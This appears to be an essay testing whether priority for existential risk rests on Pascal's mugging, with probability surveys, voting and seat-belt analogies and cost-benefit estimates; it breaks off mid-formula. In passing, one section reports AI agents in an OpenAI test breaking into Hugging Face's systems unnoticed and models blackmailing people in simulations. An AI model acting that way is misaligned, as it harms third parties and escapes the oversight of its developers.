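# Whether Priority for Existential Risk Can Be Justified Without Pascal's Mugging

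## Pascal's mugging and the charge against existential-risk work

Existential risk is the risk of an existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or an event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential. The causes usually discussed are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence. Some philosophers and philanthropists think reducing this risk should take priority over other good causes, such as global health. Many of them are longtermists, who think effects on the far future are a key moral priority. Strong longtermists think those effects matter most in today's most important decisions.

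Critics object that the case for this ranking relies on a misleading multiplication. Its defenders multiply a very small chance of preventing a catastrophe by the enormous number of people who might live if humanity survives, and the product exceeds anything a hospital or a malaria charity can offer. The critics add that a con artist could use the same reasoning to talk someone out of their wallet, a con that philosophers call "Pascal's mugging".

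For years the dispute stayed mostly in journals and on internet forums. The odds of extinction became a popular subject in September 2026. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from the AI company Anthropic in a public post that month, and millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more.

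### Expected value and the mugger

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The online essay *Tiny probabilities of great value* compares two charities. Charity A will certainly save one life, while charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people and will otherwise save nobody. B's expected value is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 lives, compared with one for A. Someone who maximises expected value therefore gives to B, knowing that the money will very probably achieve nothing.

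Many people would accept that. But the expected number of lives saved is still ten if the chance drops to 0.1% and the number of people rises to 10,000, and it is still ten for Charity Z, which has a 10⁻²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ lives. The maximiser must therefore prefer Z to A as well, and let one person die for a gamble that will almost certainly save no one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) turns this feature into a story. A stranger threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless the victim hands over five dollars. The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high, and the mugger's number has one more arrow.

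Yudkowsky had in mind Solomonoff induction, a theory of probability on which each extra bit in the shortest computer program that describes a hypothesis halves the hypothesis's probability. A very short program can describe 3↑↑↑↑3, so the size of a threat can grow far faster than its probability shrinks. If the probability were a decimal point followed by as many zeros as would fill the Bible and then a 1, multiplying it by 3↑↑↑↑3 would still give roughly 3↑↑↑↑3. Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than hand over the money. He worried about an AI that followed the calculation without that reluctance, and he left the problem open.

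Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) retells the problem as a dialogue with the mathematician Blaise Pascal. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers to return a multiple of the wallet's contents tomorrow if Pascal hands it over now. Pascal sees one chance in a thousand that the mugger would keep a promise to pay back tenfold. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the contents, but Pascal still declines. He thinks a stranger is much less likely to produce 20,000 livres than 100, and his probability falls fast enough as the payoff rises that the larger offer is still not worth accepting.

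The mugger then changes his story and claims to come from the Seventh Dimension, with the power to grant any finite amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance that this is true, and that the mugger will keep any promise he makes, at one in ten quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). Because this probability doesn't fall as the promise grows, the mugger only has to promise enough. He offers 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days for a wallet worth one happy day. The offer is worth 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 happy days in expectation, 99 more than the wallet, so Pascal hands it over.

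The mugging needs only a finite reward. For any probability *p* above zero and any cost *c*, a reward larger than *c*/*p* is enough to make the expected gain exceed the cost. Pascal's original wager, that one should believe in God because heaven is infinitely good, relied on an infinite reward, which gave critics a reply. For every god who rewards belief, one can imagine another who rewards disbelief, and if both rewards are infinite, it is easy to argue that they cancel. Finite rewards don't cancel so easily. If paying the mugger is even slightly more likely to save the 3↑↑↑↑3 people than to doom them, that difference multiplied by the stakes still far outweighs five dollars. In Bostrom's version, Pascal says he has come to distrust infinite values, and the mugger assures him that his own powers are "strictly finite".

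Pascal's reasoning does depend on unbounded value, the assumption that the value of outcomes has no upper limit, for instance because each further happy life adds as much as the last. He explicitly accepts that 2,000 happy days are exactly twice as good as 1,000, and so on without end. If he had held instead that nothing could be worth more to him than a million happy days, the mugger's best offer, at odds of 10⁻¹⁶, would have been worth a ten-billionth of a happy day, and Pascal would have kept his wallet.

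Anyone who maximises expected value and accepts unbounded value must also accept fanaticism, the view that for any certain good and any probability above zero, some payoff is large enough to make the gamble better. Fanaticism requires the victim to hand over the wallet only if the probability they assign to the mugger keeping the promise stays roughly constant as the promised payoff grows, which is why the mugger had to switch from offering money to offering magic.

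Wilkinson defends fanaticism, despite its name, in *In defence of fanaticism*, arguing that the alternatives are worse. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, defends an intermediate view on which rationality permits a range of attitudes to gambles with small probabilities and high stakes. Others think that fanatical theories should be rejected and, according to *Fanaticism*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, that the case for longtermism might have to be rejected too.

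### From the wallet to the human future

Bostrom also made the calculation that critics compare with the mugging. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he conservatively assumed that Earth would stay habitable for another billion years, with a billion people alive at any time. If each life lasts a century, that makes 10⁹ × 10⁹ ÷ 100 = 10¹⁶ future lives. He then considered cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸), which would save an expected 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives, or a hundred times a million. A donor who accepts this calculation should prefer a reduction in risk too small to measure over saving a million people for certain.

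Bostrom also gave a much larger estimate of 10⁵² lives, for a future in which humanity's descendants settle space and live as minds running on computers. He calculated that if this estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as saving a billion people, or 10²⁰ lives. The correct product is 10³⁰ lives, ten billion times the published figure, because 1% of 10⁵² is 10⁵⁰ and the cut in risk is 10⁻²⁰.

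The slip understates Bostrom's case, so it doesn't weaken his conclusion. It is still a fair illustration of what makes people uneasy, since an error of ten orders of magnitude made no difference to what one ought to do.

Bostrom's conservative calculation differs from the mugging because its figure of 10¹⁶ lives comes from estimates of how long the Earth will remain habitable, whereas the mugger can always raise his offer. The calculation requires only that value keep rising in proportion to the number of lives up to 10¹⁶, not that value be unbounded. But the usual reason for believing this is that each life counts as much as the last, which gives no reason to stop at 10¹⁶. A person who holds that view will have trouble explaining why they should not pay the mugger.

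Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) removes most of the remaining difference between the mugging and the case for existential-risk work by having the mugger cite existential-risk research. In a present-day pub, a stranger asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. He produces papers by Bostrom and others as evidence that ten quadrillion (10¹⁶) people could live on Earth in the future. He then says that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will kill everyone, and that the brewery that makes this beer also develops vaccines but is £2 short on the electricity bill for the plant that could stop the plague. The descendant gives the plague story a probability of one in a billion and the brewery story, if the plague is real, one in a million. The combined probability is 10⁻¹⁵, so buying the pint would save an expected 10⁻¹⁵ × 10¹⁶ = 10 lives.

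Pascal then finds an objection that the original victim lacked. Averting this catastrophe does not secure the whole billion years, because another may follow, and he is 99% sure that one will. The mugger accepts the point and divides the expected benefit by a hundred, which leaves a tenth of a life. At 20,000 days to a life, that is 2,000 days (Balfour mistakenly writes two hundred). This is still a bargain for £2, so Pascal buys the drink.

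In the second half of the dialogue, the mugger no longer needs to lie. Every action has some tiny effect on the chance of extinction. If Pascal drives to one grocery shop, he passes a diplomatic building and might crash into an envoy who is about to conclude a peace treaty. Pascal invents a counter-story, in which the same shop's soothing blue packaging will keep some future leader from a rash decision, and he hopes that the two stories balance. The mugger replies that two probabilities are hardly ever exactly equal, and that with stakes this high even the smallest difference determines which shop Pascal should choose. Pascal must now make every choice, including where to shop, by its effect on the chance of human extinction.

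Balfour's Pascal, like Bostrom's, makes up his credences on the spot without evidence, and the mistake may lie there rather than in multiplying them by the payoff. But a defender of existential-risk work who makes this reply has to show that the probabilities used to justify that work are better supported.

### The charge in 2026

In public argument the charge usually appears without Pascal's name. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for the AI industry to "pace the frontier". *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, a commentary published afterwards in Homeland Security Newswire, objected that talk of existential danger distorts how we weigh policies. Once extinction is on one side of the calculation, it argued, "almost any cost on the other side becomes tolerable", although we can infer little about an outcome's probability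 from its severity.

The piece's model of good conduct is the Manhattan Project. In 1942 its physicists asked whether an atomic explosion could set off a self-sustaining reaction in the atmosphere, and Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that it could not. The Trinity test went ahead three years later.

As a complaint about arithmetic, this is right about some calculations but not others. The risk of extinction justifies almost any sacrifice only if the value placed on survival is so large that multiplying it by any realistic probability still gives a large number. A one-in-a-quadrillion chance that everyone now alive will die justifies very little. The nuclear example also supports a good deal of work on existential risk, because the physicists investigated a remote possibility before the test.

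Some people do argue that existential risks deserve attention even at tiny odds because the stakes are so large. *We're all going to die?* (2026), by a political scientist, says that many colleagues are rightly sceptical of technology executives' doomsday odds, but that the consequences are large enough to be worth discussing even if the odds are minuscule. Discussing a risk takes little effort, though, so the case for doing so hardly needs to multiply a tiny probability by a huge loss.

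A separate objection is often raised alongside this one. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that policymakers should not act on estimates of the probability of extinction from AI, because no validated method produces them. It grants that a 10% chance over a few decades would obviously make the problem a top priority for society. The paper disputes how the estimates are made, whereas someone who makes the charge of Pascal's mugging can accept an estimate and object to how it is used to set priorities.

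People also use the label too freely. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* entry warns against applying it to high stakes alone, since a mugging also requires a very small probability. A common reply to the charge, made in *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, is that 10% is an ordinary probability.

### What an argument must do to escape

A critic who asks for a justification "without expected-value reasoning" might be asking for any of three things:

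- The argument does without astronomical stakes. It may still multiply, but with capped stakes, meaning that it counts only a limited value, such as the lives of people alive today.
- The argument does without tiny probabilities. The stakes can be as large as you like, provided that the effort has a reasonable chance of affecting the outcome.
- The argument does without maximising expected value at all, and relies on another decision rule, or on a duty, or on a principle of precaution.

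An argument can avoid one of these features and still have another. Counting only living people removes the astronomical number but leaves the tiny probability unchanged. A strict duty never to expose others to destruction involves no multiplication, yet it might forbid an act over a one-in-a-quadrillion danger, which is much the same predicament as Pascal's in the grocery shop.

Four questions bring out whether a particular argument escapes, and how much it proves if it does.

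1. Does the conclusion survive capped stakes?
2. Does it rest on a tiny probability of making a difference?
3. Would it change if that probability fell a thousandfold?
4. Does the argument rank causes, or does it show only that existential risk deserves more than it gets?

The probability of making a difference is the probability that a given effort averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. The baseline risk is the probability that the catastrophe happens without that effort. The baseline risk could be 10% while the probability that a particular donation averts the catastrophe is one in a billion, and the mugging charge concerns the second probability.

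There is no agreed threshold below which a probability counts as "tiny". Few people are bothered by Charity B's 1%, though nearly everyone is bothered by Pascal's 10⁻¹⁶ in Bostrom's version. The thousandfold question helps because we can ask it without settling on a threshold. If an argument concerns a real danger, learning that one's efforts are a thousand times less effective than one thought ought to matter a great deal.

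Bostrom's conservative calculation and Balfour's pint (before Pascal's 99% objection) illustrate the questions. The table gives the expected lives saved, first counting all 10¹⁶ future lives and then counting only the roughly eight billion people alive today.

| Case | Probability of making a difference | 10¹⁶ lives counted | 8 billion lives counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's cut in risk | 10⁻⁸ | 100,000,000 | 80 |
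| The same, a thousand times smaller | 10⁻¹¹ | 100,000 | 0.08 |
| Balfour's pint | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10 | 0.000008 |
| The same, a thousand times smaller | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.01 | 0.000000008 |

If we count every future life, the £2 pint saves lives at 20p each. If the probability were a thousand times lower, each life would cost £200, still far less than the few thousand pounds that the best malaria charities need. A buyer who learned that the probability was that much lower should therefore keep buying.

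With the stakes capped, the expected cost of saving a life starts at £250,000 and rises to £250 million after the same cut in credence. No one would pay the higher price, so evidence again affects the decision. The first offer is still not ridiculous, because governments of rich countries spend more than £250,000 per life saved on road safety. If Pascal's generous credences were right, a transport ministry might reasonably buy the stranger a beer, but a donor choosing between the beer and malaria nets should still buy the nets, which save lives for less.

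## How likely an effort is to make the difference

Balfour's mugger offered odds of one in 10¹⁵. The most common reply in defense of work on AI risk is that its odds are much better. *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (Yudkowsky, 2009), an early version of this reply, argues that the flaw in Pascal's wager is not the size of the payoff, so people are wrong to dismiss a gamble as another Pascal's wager just because its payoff is large. A large payoff doesn't make the chance of winning small, and it doesn't guarantee that some opposite possibility will cancel it out.

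Whether this reply works for AI depends first on how likely an AI catastrophe is.

### Estimates of the baseline risk

The most widely repeated figure of September 2026 came from Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that he put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. This was his personal view about future systems, and he later added that the risk from today's models is low, according to Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'*. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but also said that nobody knows how to estimate it. Others,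 such as the AI researcher Paul Christiano, avoid numbers. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

Larger groups have answered the question in several surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, gives the medians. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet questioned 50 Nordic researchers and experts, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. In TVW's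 *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute paraphrases a survey by the research group AI Impacts.

| Who answered | Event | By when | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, Forecasting Research Institute (median) | AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of people | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.3% / 2% / 5% |
| Superforecasters, same survey (median) | The same | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.1% / 0.88% / 2.4% |
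| AI researchers, Cybernews | A catastrophe caused by AI | This century | More than four in ten said at least 10% |
| Nordic researchers and experts, Svenska Dagbladet | Extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control | 2050 | From "low" to 60–80%; some thought too little was known to say |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts, as Scher paraphrased it | AI "kills us all if we keep building it" | Not given | About 10% |
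| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Above 10% |

These numbers come from different questions. Extinction would kill more than 10% of people, so the experts' median probability of extinction by 2050 can be no higher than the 2% they gave for deaths on that scale. Hubinger's figure is at least five times as high, even though it is for a worse event and a shorter period. However, the Forecasting Research Institute's question leaves out a future in which humans survive but permanently lose control, which the Nordic survey counted.

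Sceptics mostly question the evidence behind the numbers. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, and predictions of extinction come with few details anyone could check. But even if a sceptic divides the superforecasters' 2.4% by a hundred, the result is still more than a trillion times the probability Pascal gave to his mugger's keeping his promise.

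The forecasters answered in late spring, before the summer's incidents. During a test at OpenAI, about 700 AI agents hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, without the researchers knowing. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. Financial Express cautions that controlled experiments, in which models have blackmailed people in simulated settings, don't show that current systems can escape into the real world. That is fair for the simulations, but the OpenAI agents broke into a real company's systems.

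We now know that agents will sometimes use illegal means to finish an assigned task, that hundreds of them can coordinate to do so, and that a leading developer can fail to notice. The agents were trying to solve a problem, though, and nothing about the break-in suggests that harming people was a goal. The break-in also provides little evidence about the later steps toward extinction. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that an attempt to build a lethal virus would more likely fail than succeed, because one wrong temperature or one step out of order ruins the attempt. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replied, in effect, that a clever enough system could trick a human into doing the laboratory work.

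The incidents should raise someone's estimate by an amount that depends on how much more likely they were in a world heading for catastrophe than in a safe one. Suppose someone started at 5% and thinks the incidents were twice as likely in the world heading for catastrophe. Their odds go from 5:95 to 10:95, a probability of about 9.5%. Someone who thinks capable agents would cheat on tests in either world should stay at 5%.

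### God's coin

In April 2026 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that none of this settles whether AI safety is a Pascal's mugging. He thought that both the people who call it one and those who reply "but the risk is high" are wrong.

Imagine that God will flip a coin at the end of time. If it lands heads, everyone goes to heaven, and if it lands tails, everyone goes to hell. A stranger in a dark alley says he can make the coin land heads, and will do it in return for your wallet. You think there is one chance in a bajillion that he is telling the truth, but he reminds you that the coin will decide the fate of ten bajillion people. You say this sounds like a Pascal's mugging. The stranger replies that it can't be, because the outcome he is offering to prevent has a 50% probability.

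Nobody should find this persuasive, and the reason is easy to see once the two probabilities are apart:

probability of making a difference = baseline risk × probability that the effort averts the catastrophe, if it would otherwise happen

For the stranger, this probability is ½ × 1/bajillion. Multiplying it by ten bajillion people gives five people saved from hell in expectation, which is why an expected-value maximiser pays. The 50% hardly matters. If the coin had only a 1% chance of landing tails, the expected number would be a tenth of a person, but the stranger could restore it to five by raising the number of people to 500 bajillion.

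A high baseline risk is therefore necessary for a good chance of making a difference, because the chance that an effort averts a catastrophe can't be higher than the chance that the catastrophe would happen without it. But the likelihood of an AI catastrophe isn't enough to show that working on AI safety is not a mugging. That conclusion also requires the premise that if the risk is high, the chance of averting it is high too.

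One reader defended the original reply, arguing that people who make it are usually discussing what society or the US government should do, and that everyone in those discussions assumes strong action could reduce the risk. Thornley agreed that this premise is safe enough to leave unstated when the question is about governments. But he had mostly heard the reply in conversations with individuals worried about their own careers, and he thought the premise was far too doubtful to leave unstated in their case.

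He nevertheless believes that it holds for individuals, or holds well enough. He argued that the outcome is still undecided and that his readers are at most about four degrees of separation from presidents and the heads of AI companies, so they can influence those people indirectly. Their chances of making the difference are much better than vanishingly small.

That last comparison sets a very low bar, since a bajillion can be as large as one likes. A short chain of acquaintances doesn't guarantee a high probability either. Suppose that each of four people has a one-in-ten chance of persuading the next, that the message then has a 1% chance of changing a president's decision, and that the decision has a 1% chance of averting the catastrophe. The overall chance is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² × 10⁻², or one in 100 million. A persistent person could try many times, and someone who already knows a senator could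 skip a few links, but the argument depends on estimates of these probabilities, and Thornley gave none.

One reader asked Thornley how likely an effort is to make the difference, given how many other people are working on the same outcome. Another said that everyone they knew who declined to donate to AI safety did so because they thought the chance of a positive influence was too low, and Thornley answered that this was exactly the right thing to argue about. A third pointed out that an effort that might avert a catastrophe might also cause one. When someone asked whether searching for a cancer treatment is a Pascal's mugging too, a critic replied that cancer researchers have a decent chance of a real advance and can tell when they have made one.

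### One in a million

Suppose the baseline risk of catastrophe is 10%, and 10,000 people working on the problem can together reduce it to 9%. If they share the credit equally, each has a one in a million chance (0.01 ÷ 10,000) of averting the catastrophe.

The 10% baseline risk barely affects this result. If it were 50% and the same people could bring it down to 49%, each person's share would still be one in a million. The result depends on the reduction of one percentage point, which is an assumption, as is the equal division of credit. A newcomer to a crowded field may well add less than the average.

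People routinely act on one-in-a-million chances. Greaves and MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) gives the examples of cycling 35 miles and driving 500 miles, which each carry about a one-in-a-million risk of death. Nobody calls it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seat belt. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, and engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million, yet pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators and plan for one before every take-off. The chance that an asteroid big enough to end civilisation will hit Earth in a given century is perhaps one in a million to one in ten million, and most people are glad that someone is looking for such asteroids.

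These comparisons show that a probability of one in a million isn't too small to take seriously. They don't quite show that a career at those odds is like wearing a seat belt, because drivers buckle up thousands of times, while the AI safety worker's one in a million covers a whole career. Someone who drives 500,000 miles in a lifetime has about a one-in-a-thousand risk of dying in a crash. If a seat belt cuts that risk by a third, always wearing one has roughly a one-in-3,000 chance of saving their life. The asteroid hunters are a closer match, since they too will probably never see the event they are guarding against.

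Some people inside effective altruism set the threshold much higher. One participant in the forum debates estimated that a single AI safety career has about a 50 in a million chance, or less, of making the difference, and said that this seemed "pretty Pascalian". They would not devote their life to a religion at those odds, even for infinite bliss. Another participant replied that 50 in a million is one in 20,000, and that people happily enter lotteries with those odds if the prize is good enough. The first answered that it depends on how much a person stakes, so a career in nuclear policy is Pascalian but voting, which takes an hour, is not.

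On this view, "Pascalian" means committing most of what one has to a plan that will almost certainly achieve nothing, rather than just acting on a very small probability. It is reasonable to dislike this, but the same objection applies equally to many careers in basic science, and it doesn't apply to giving a tenth of one's income.

### Many small contributions

If 10,000 people each contribute one in a million, they contribute one in a hundred together. Does this answer the charge?

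*Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* argues that people should not ignore a problem just because their own odds of solving it are low, since nobody would then work on problems that people can solve only together. Kosonen (2023) takes up the same point in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*. The online *Summary* of her paper calls the opposing view the No Difference Argument, which holds that we should ignore our chance of averting extinction because it is so low. She imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many possible defences, each cheap and very unlikely to work. Anyone who assesses them one at a time and ignores tiny probabilities will launch none.

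If her case involves ten million interceptors, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of success, the probability that at least one works is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000,000, or about 99.995%, so it would be absurd not to launch them.

This argument doesn't work for the mugger. If ten million people each hand him a wallet, their chances don't add up, because either he has magic powers or he doesn't. The probability that all the wallets together achieve anything is still about 10⁻¹⁶. So a better test than an individual's odds is whether the effort at full strength would have a reasonable chance of working. AI safety passes this test if the percentage-point estimate is anywhere near right.

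A government can run the effort at or near full strength. If it can fund all 10,000 workers, it can cut the risk from 10% to 9%. That one-in-a-hundred chance of averting a catastrophe is no more unusual than the chances governments consider when they build flood defences. Greaves and MacAskill reach a similar conclusion using a much more cautious estimate. They think it reasonable to believe that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. Kosonen gets the same figure by assuming a 0.1% risk of extinction from AI over a century and a 1% proportional cut in it. A one-in-100,000 chance is ten times the risk of a 500-mile drive. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, also suggest that the standard case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals.

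Greaves and MacAskill concede that "things are less clear on the individual level". If $10,000 has a proportional effect, it has a one in ten billion chance of averting the catastrophe. (Their paper gives the larger sum as $10 billion here, which would make the chance one in 100 billion. The published answer fits the $1 billion they use elsewhere.) They doubt that any commonplace, non-fanatical decision depends on odds that low. Their closest example is putting on a seat belt for a one-mile drive, which lowers the risk of death by about one in a billion, and they suspect that people don't buckle up because of that reduction.

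| Effort | Probability of making a difference |
|---|---|
| All 10,000 workers in the example | 1 in 100 |
| $1 billion on AI safety (Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound) | 1 in 100,000 |
| One worker in the example | 1 in 1 million |
| A seat belt on a one-mile drive | 1 in 1 billion |
| $10,000 to AI safety (Kosonen) | 1 in 10 billion |
| $10,000 to pandemic prevention (Kosonen) | 1 in 50 trillion |
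| Paying Bostrom's mugger | 1 in 10,000 trillion |
| $10,000 to asteroid detection (Kosonen) | 1 in 33,000 trillion |

The last two rows are a problem for sorting good bets from muggings by probability alone. A gift to asteroid detection is less likely to make the difference than a gift to a man who says he is from the Seventh Dimension. Only the second gift is ridiculous, because asteroid detection as a whole has an effect and we understand how it works.

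A small donor's chance of making the difference is usually compared to a voter's. The chance that one vote decides an election is roughly *k*/*n*, where *n* is the number of voters and *k* is between 1 and 10, depending on how close the race is. With 30 million voters and *k* = 3, the chance is one in ten million. If the better party would make each of those voters £100 better off, £3 billion is at stake and the vote is worth £300 in expectation, a good return on an hour's work. The size of the electorate cancels out, because doubling it halves the chance of being decisive but doubles the number of people who benefit. So if it is sensible to vote in a village for the sake of one's neighbours, it is hard to see why doing so in a large country would be a case of Pascal's mugging.

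Acting on a tiny chance of making the difference can be reasonable, as long as the stakes are not too large for the number of people who share the decision. Voters also have reasons to turn out that a donor may lack. They can estimate their chances from past elections, and a vote for the losing side still changes the totals that parties respond to.

None of this raises the donor's own probability of making the difference. A commenter on the *Summary* makes this objection to Kosonen, arguing that a consequentialist compares only the options actually available, and a single donor can't choose that everyone gives. If the other donors will act the same way regardless, a $10,000 gift has a one in ten billion chance of making the difference, even though a hundred thousand such gifts would together have a one in 100,000 chance.

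One answer is to question why the probability of making a difference should be assessed per individual. If a career has a one-in-a-million chance of averting catastrophe, a single day of it has a chance of perhaps one in ten billion, yet nobody thinks that a worthwhile career consists of 10,000 Pascal's muggings. But this doesn't answer the commenter's objection, because a person planning a career controls all of its days and doesn't control the other donors.

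Two theories would let the donor count other people's donations along with his own. Rule utilitarians judge a rule by what would happen if everyone followed it, and "ignore your own small chance" does badly on that test. Evidential decision theorists treat their own choice as evidence of what similar people will choose, so if the donor gives, he should expect many others to give too. The commenter isn't convinced by either theory. He can't choose the rule everyone else follows, and he doubts that his choice is correlated with enough other people's to matter, unless one counts copies of him across an enormous multiverse.

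We intuitively approve of the government's spending but balk at the donor's, so we have to give up one set of intuitions. Greaves and MacAskill instead tentatively prefer to distrust the intuitions about very small probabilities, which psychologists have found people handle badly. They call fanaticism one of the most plausible ways for the argument for strong longtermism to fail, and *Some thoughts on fanaticism* criticizes the rest of *Essays on Longtermism*, the later volume that includes their paper, for paying it relatively little attention.

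A donor who does not share their distrust can consistently want the government to spend billions on AI safety while giving her own $10,000 to a malaria charity. If she inherits a billion dollars, or joins a fund that will go ahead only with thousands of other donors, her probability of making a difference rises and she has to reconsider where to give.

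## The case that counts only people alive today

Extinction would kill everyone now alive, about 8.2 billion people. Someone who gives no weight to people not yet born can still ask how much it is worth spending to reduce that risk. This calculation does little to help the mugger, because he can't raise the stakes above 8.2 billion lives, whatever he promises.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers recently reasoned this way on his blog. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, explains why he agreed to advise the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which Jacob Tsimerman is setting up after winning a Fields Medal and leaving mathematical research. If mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, Gowers writes, that is surely worth doing, because the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. (He means 0.1 percentage points, since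 0.001 × 8.2 billion = 8.2 million.)

Gowers doesn't claim that mathematicians can do this. Until recently he worried more about climate change, and he joined because he doesn't know how worried he should be. If the mathematicians' effect were a thousand times smaller, the expected number of lives saved would be 8,200. That would still be an excellent return for a small institute, but a poor one for a project costing billions.

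### What a government pays to save a life

Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. Suppose that 10,000 people each face a one-in-10,000 risk of dying this year, and each would pay $1,180 to eliminate it. Together they would pay $11.8 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life, and governments will spend that much to prevent one death on average. Economists estimate it by asking people what they would pay, or from what people spend on smoke alarms and the extra they earn in dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

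Shulman and Thornley apply this price to catastrophes in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and they list measures the US government could take against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. Their argument has five steps.

1. The whole package would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and would cut the decade's risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.
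2. The world has fewer than nine billion people, so an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5/9. The package therefore cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
3. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
4. At $7 million each, the lowest official figure, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. Governments discount future benefits. If all the costs come at the start and all the benefits at the end, a discount rate of 7% a year leaves $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion.

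The benefits therefore exceed the costs by about $246 billion. Roughly 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans alive today, and their share alone is worth about $517 billion.

Most of these assumptions are cautious. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the cut in risk. With that estimate, the $11.8 million figure and a 3% discount rate, the benefits come to more than 20 times the costs. They also leave out the lives of foreigners and the benefit of preventing smaller disasters.

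The margin is thinner if one values years of life instead. At $100,000 per year of healthy life, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth about $412 billion, barely more than the package costs. At $50,000, an old threshold that American health researchers still cite, the package as a whole would pass only if it cut the risk by more than 0.1 points. Shulman and Thornley think that threshold is badly out of date, and that many of the individual measures would pass even if it were used.

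The case depends on step 1, which is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine an enormous set of possible worlds that differ in whatever we are unsure about, in proportion to the evidence. They claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of these worlds, which is a risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points. They combine published estimates for the three dangers to put the decade's total risk at about 1.85%, so the package would need to remove about a twentieth of it. That is a modest claim for $400 billion, but their preferred figure of 0.5 points is less modest because it is more than a quarter of the total risk.

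AI also accounts for very little of the package. Of the $319.6 billion in itemised costs, up to $10 billion is for AI safety and governance and another $10 billion is for nuclear measures. Nearly all the rest is for defence against pandemics, which has a separate justification. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the annual risk of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures cost. We also know roughly how often pandemics that bad occur, but there is no comparable record for AI disasters.

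The AI spending therefore has to be assessed separately. If cutting the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, then spending $10 billion is worthwhile if it cuts that risk by about 0.0015 points, or one in 65,000. Someone who thinks the risk from AI is real at all will probably find it easy to believe that $10 billion would do that.

### Jones's spending formula

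The economist Charles Jones considers AI alone. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, models a typical person with income *y*, who spends *x* on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, *c* = *y* − *x*. At the end of the period everyone dies with probability δ(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. The person chooses *x* to maximise

u(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β*V*

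where u(*c*) is the utility of consuming *c* now, *V* is the utility of the rest of one's life, and β discounts it because it comes later. People should keep spending until the last dollar costs them as much in consumption as it gains them in safety:

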